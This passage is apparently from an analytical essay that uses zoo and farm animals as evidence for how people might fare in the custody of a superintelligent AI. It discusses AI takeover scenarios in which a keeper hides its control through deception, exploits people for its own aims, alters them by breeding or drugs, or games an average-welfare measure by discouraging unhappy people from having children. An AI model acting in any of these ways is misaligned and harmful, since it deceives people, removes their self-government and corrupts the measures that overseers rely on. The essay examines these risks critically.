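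Artificial purpose is much like what zoos call enrichment, so it might relieve a good deal of boredom without curing it. The Mars-500 crew are an encouraging case, since they ran a simulated spacecraft and all stayed to the end. But researchers wanted the results, so the crew's work had a real use. Nobody has tested whether people would keep up the effort for decades if they knew a task existed only to occupy them.

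Generous provision might even harm people, as constant food and little exercise may have harmed king penguins in zoos. An AI keeper could prevent similar harm by making people exercise, but that would take another decision away from them. Better provision therefore improves the outlook for survival and comfort much more than it reduces the main risk, which is the loss of control.

### Captives who can talk

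Zookeepers have to work out what is wrong with an animal from its pacing, its hormones or the deaths of its young, but people can complain. An AI keeper that listened could correct a bad diet within days, whereas zoos took decades to learn how to feed giraffes. This should improve the forecast for people if they speak honestly and the keeper acts on what they say.

People could tell an AI keeper what they need, but that might not be enough for them to thrive. Prisoners can talk, and many are depressed. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, compares people living under a superintelligent AI with dogs and cats that work to please their owners. He expects that people would pander even to a friendly AI, to reduce the chance of its turning against them. He also expects that worrying about its reactions would make it harder for them to plan their lives. An AI might see past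 the flattery by monitoring their sleep, faces and movements, but people who knew it watched them so closely would have more reason to guard their behaviour.

It would help if people could complain anonymously to someone outside the AI's control. In full custody, where they would most need to complain, there might be no such person, so their ability to talk would be least useful there.

### Captives who know they have a keeper

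People would know that they had a keeper and could imagine life without one, whereas a polar bear presumably has no idea that it could have lived somewhere else. This knowledge would probably make custody worse for people who had never agreed to it than the animal evidence suggests. The people in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario are unhappy largely because they understand their position.

Knowledge can also make confinement easier to bear. Schulz's nursing-home residents, for example, seem to have coped better when they knew when to expect a visitor. An AI that announced its decisions well in advance and explained them might spare people some distress without giving up any power.

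The protector god avoids resentment by hiding. But people cannot consent to a keeper they do not know about, and consent is one of the conditions the better human cases share. If people discovered the deception, they would have reason to wonder what else the AI had arranged. A hidden keeper might score well on every measure of welfare for a long time, then do much worse than an open one once people found out.

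### A keeper with other aims

Zoos want their animals alive, healthy and usually breeding, even if they also want visitors, so the zoo evidence comes from keepers that broadly want their animals to do well. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) observes that people both care for animals and exploit them, treating pets almost as persons and livestock as tools of industry. If an AI used people for some purpose other than their welfare, farms would be a better guide than zoos.

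Farms are a discouraging precedent because they show that a keeper's need for a species can ensure its survival but not its welfare. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth, yet Yudkowsky and Soares describe how factory farms kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Even farmers on closer terms with their cattle do not let them choose their mates, because breeding affects profits.

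*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more hopeful comparison, with bees. They benefit people in ways that are hard to replace, so people have a reason to look after them, and an AI might nurture humans for similar reasons. But hens are useful too, and a keeper that values a species for its output has a reason to provide only welfare that increases output. Bees may be lucky that pollination requires them to fly freely, and there is no reason to assume that whatever an AI wanted from people would require them to be free.

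An AI that merely found people interesting might not keep them alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could preserve their brains or store a digital record of them. They also imagine it selling copies of the record to distant aliens, who might run digital humans in a kind of zoo. Evidence from captive animals could not help predict how those digital humans would fare.

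The keeper's aims could therefore change the forecast more than any other difference between an AI and a zoo. An AI that wanted people to flourish might do better than any zoo, but if it wanted something else from them, the forecast would be far too optimistic, including about their survival.

### Changing people to suit custody

The forecast so far has treated people as genetically fixed, because selective breeding would change them slowly. A mink can breed at a year old, so the farmed population may have gone through more than 100 generations since the late 1800s. At 25 years each, 100 human generations would take 2,500 years. *Are we the Wolves now?*, a forum post, describes how an AI might breed people to be more useful or predictable, as people bred dogs from wolves.

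An advanced AI would not need to wait so long. It might edit genes, or use drugs to change how people feel. Kulveit and colleagues expect that drugs for staying in pleasant mental states could become abundant even if people struggled to afford necessities. Bostrom goes further and assumes that human nature becomes fully malleable in his "solved world".

If an AI made people calmer and more contented, they would score better on most measures of welfare, but those scores would no longer show that custody suited human beings. Bostrom discusses Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired his brain to take delight in carving table legs. Bostrom argues that people who could do this would never be bored, though their activities might still be boring. Similarly, a drug that stopped a polar bear from pacing would not give the bear anything to do.

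Some changes to people might be welcome. A person who chose a treatment that made an Antarctic winter easier would still be in charge of her own mind, and she could stop taking it. The danger is greater when the keeper chooses, because it may select for its own convenience. Farmers bred chickens for meat, not for contentment in sheds, and some now grow breasts so large that they can't walk. Altering people could therefore make the forecast better or worse, and would make it harder to tell which.

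### The missing reference population

Researchers found the worst failures of zoos by comparing zoo animals with animals living elsewhere. If every elephant in 2008 had lived in a European zoo, biologists would have had little reason to think that zoo-born elephants died young. Being fat and having few calves would have seemed normal.

If all people were in the care of AI, researchers would have nobody outside to compare them with. This would affect even measures that seem to need no comparison, such as epigenetic clocks. A clock fitted only to captive penguins would show an average age acceleration of about zero, however much captivity had aged them, because its baseline would be the typical captive bird.

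An AI keeper could still vary people's housing, work or company and compare how they did, as researchers do with mice in bare and enriched cages. Such experiments can show that one kind of custody is better than another, but they can't detect a harm that every kind shares. In the Bucharest trial, foster care might have looked like a complete success if the researchers had not also tested children who lived with their own parents.

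If copies of a single AI system ran everything, there would be even less to compare, because the system could make the same mistake with everybody. Zoos in different countries try different methods, so comparing their results can reveal a mistake at one of them.

Kulveit and colleagues face a similar difficulty in measuring gradual disempowerment, because many of the systems that matter have no external reference points. They propose tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular culture that people create. These figures would measure how much control people had lost, but not how the loss affected their welfare.

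Historical records would be a partial substitute. The first generation in custody could also compare life there with their earlier lives, but they would all be dead within about a century unless medicine greatly lengthened their lives. After that, people would depend on archives that the keeper might control. The records would also describe people with older medicine and different work, so a longer life in custody might be due entirely to better drugs that people could have taken at home.

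A better safeguard would be to keep a large population outside custody, with its own land, medicine and government. If people chose where to live, the two groups might differ from the start, so a lottery among people willing to live in either place would give a fairer comparison.

People outside AI care would also need protection. AI systems that needed land or energy could take it from them, as farms and villages have taken land from the Hadza. Custody would then look good only because life outside had become so poor.

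### No acceptable way to phase people out

When a species does badly in captivity, zoos can stop replacing the animals that die, as Mason proposed for roaming carnivores such as bears. This leaves no living bear worse off, and other bears remain in the wild.

The human equivalent would be to prevent people who coped badly from having children, or to let humanity die out. Neither is acceptable. The zoo record is therefore too optimistic a guide to how people would fare, since it partly reflects zoos' freedom to give up on animals that did badly, which an ethical keeper of people could not do.

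An AI that judged itself by average welfare could improve its score by discouraging unhappy people from having children. If a tendency to cope badly were partly inherited, the average would rise over generations without anyone's conditions improving. To guard against this, an assessor would have to follow everyone who entered custody and check whether unhappy people had fewer children.

A keeper that had lost interest in people might phase them out anyway. In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the number of horses fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910 as cars replaced them. A similar fall in the human population would be the worst event in history. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people like them.

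For people who did badly, the acceptable options would be to change their conditions or let them leave. To leave, they would need somewhere to go, which is another reason to keep a population outside custody. They would also need preparation, as some of the rewilded elephants did. People born in custody might need years to learn how to earn a living and run their own affairs, and if their keeper never taught them, they could not make use of their right to leave.

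### Whether the comparison misleads

The strongest reason to distrust the zoo comparison is that it treats custody as a question about welfare, when people may be owed self-government however well they fare. Sparrow makes this case using the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, even if it never does. Like the pets of a kind owner, people under a kind AI would be free only for as long as it let them be. Van Belle notes that every government limits freedom, but Sparrow answers that citizens can contest what a government does and ultimately overthrow it, whereas a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He holds that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would dominate them if it could still harm them, though he accepts that this case strains the idea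 of domination. Animals have no self-government to lose, so evidence about their lifespans or pacing could not show that he is wrong. His argument is about whether anyone should create such a keeper, and it does not make the welfare evidence useless. Someone who thinks that nobody should have taken elephants from the wild can still want to know how to look after the ones in zoos.
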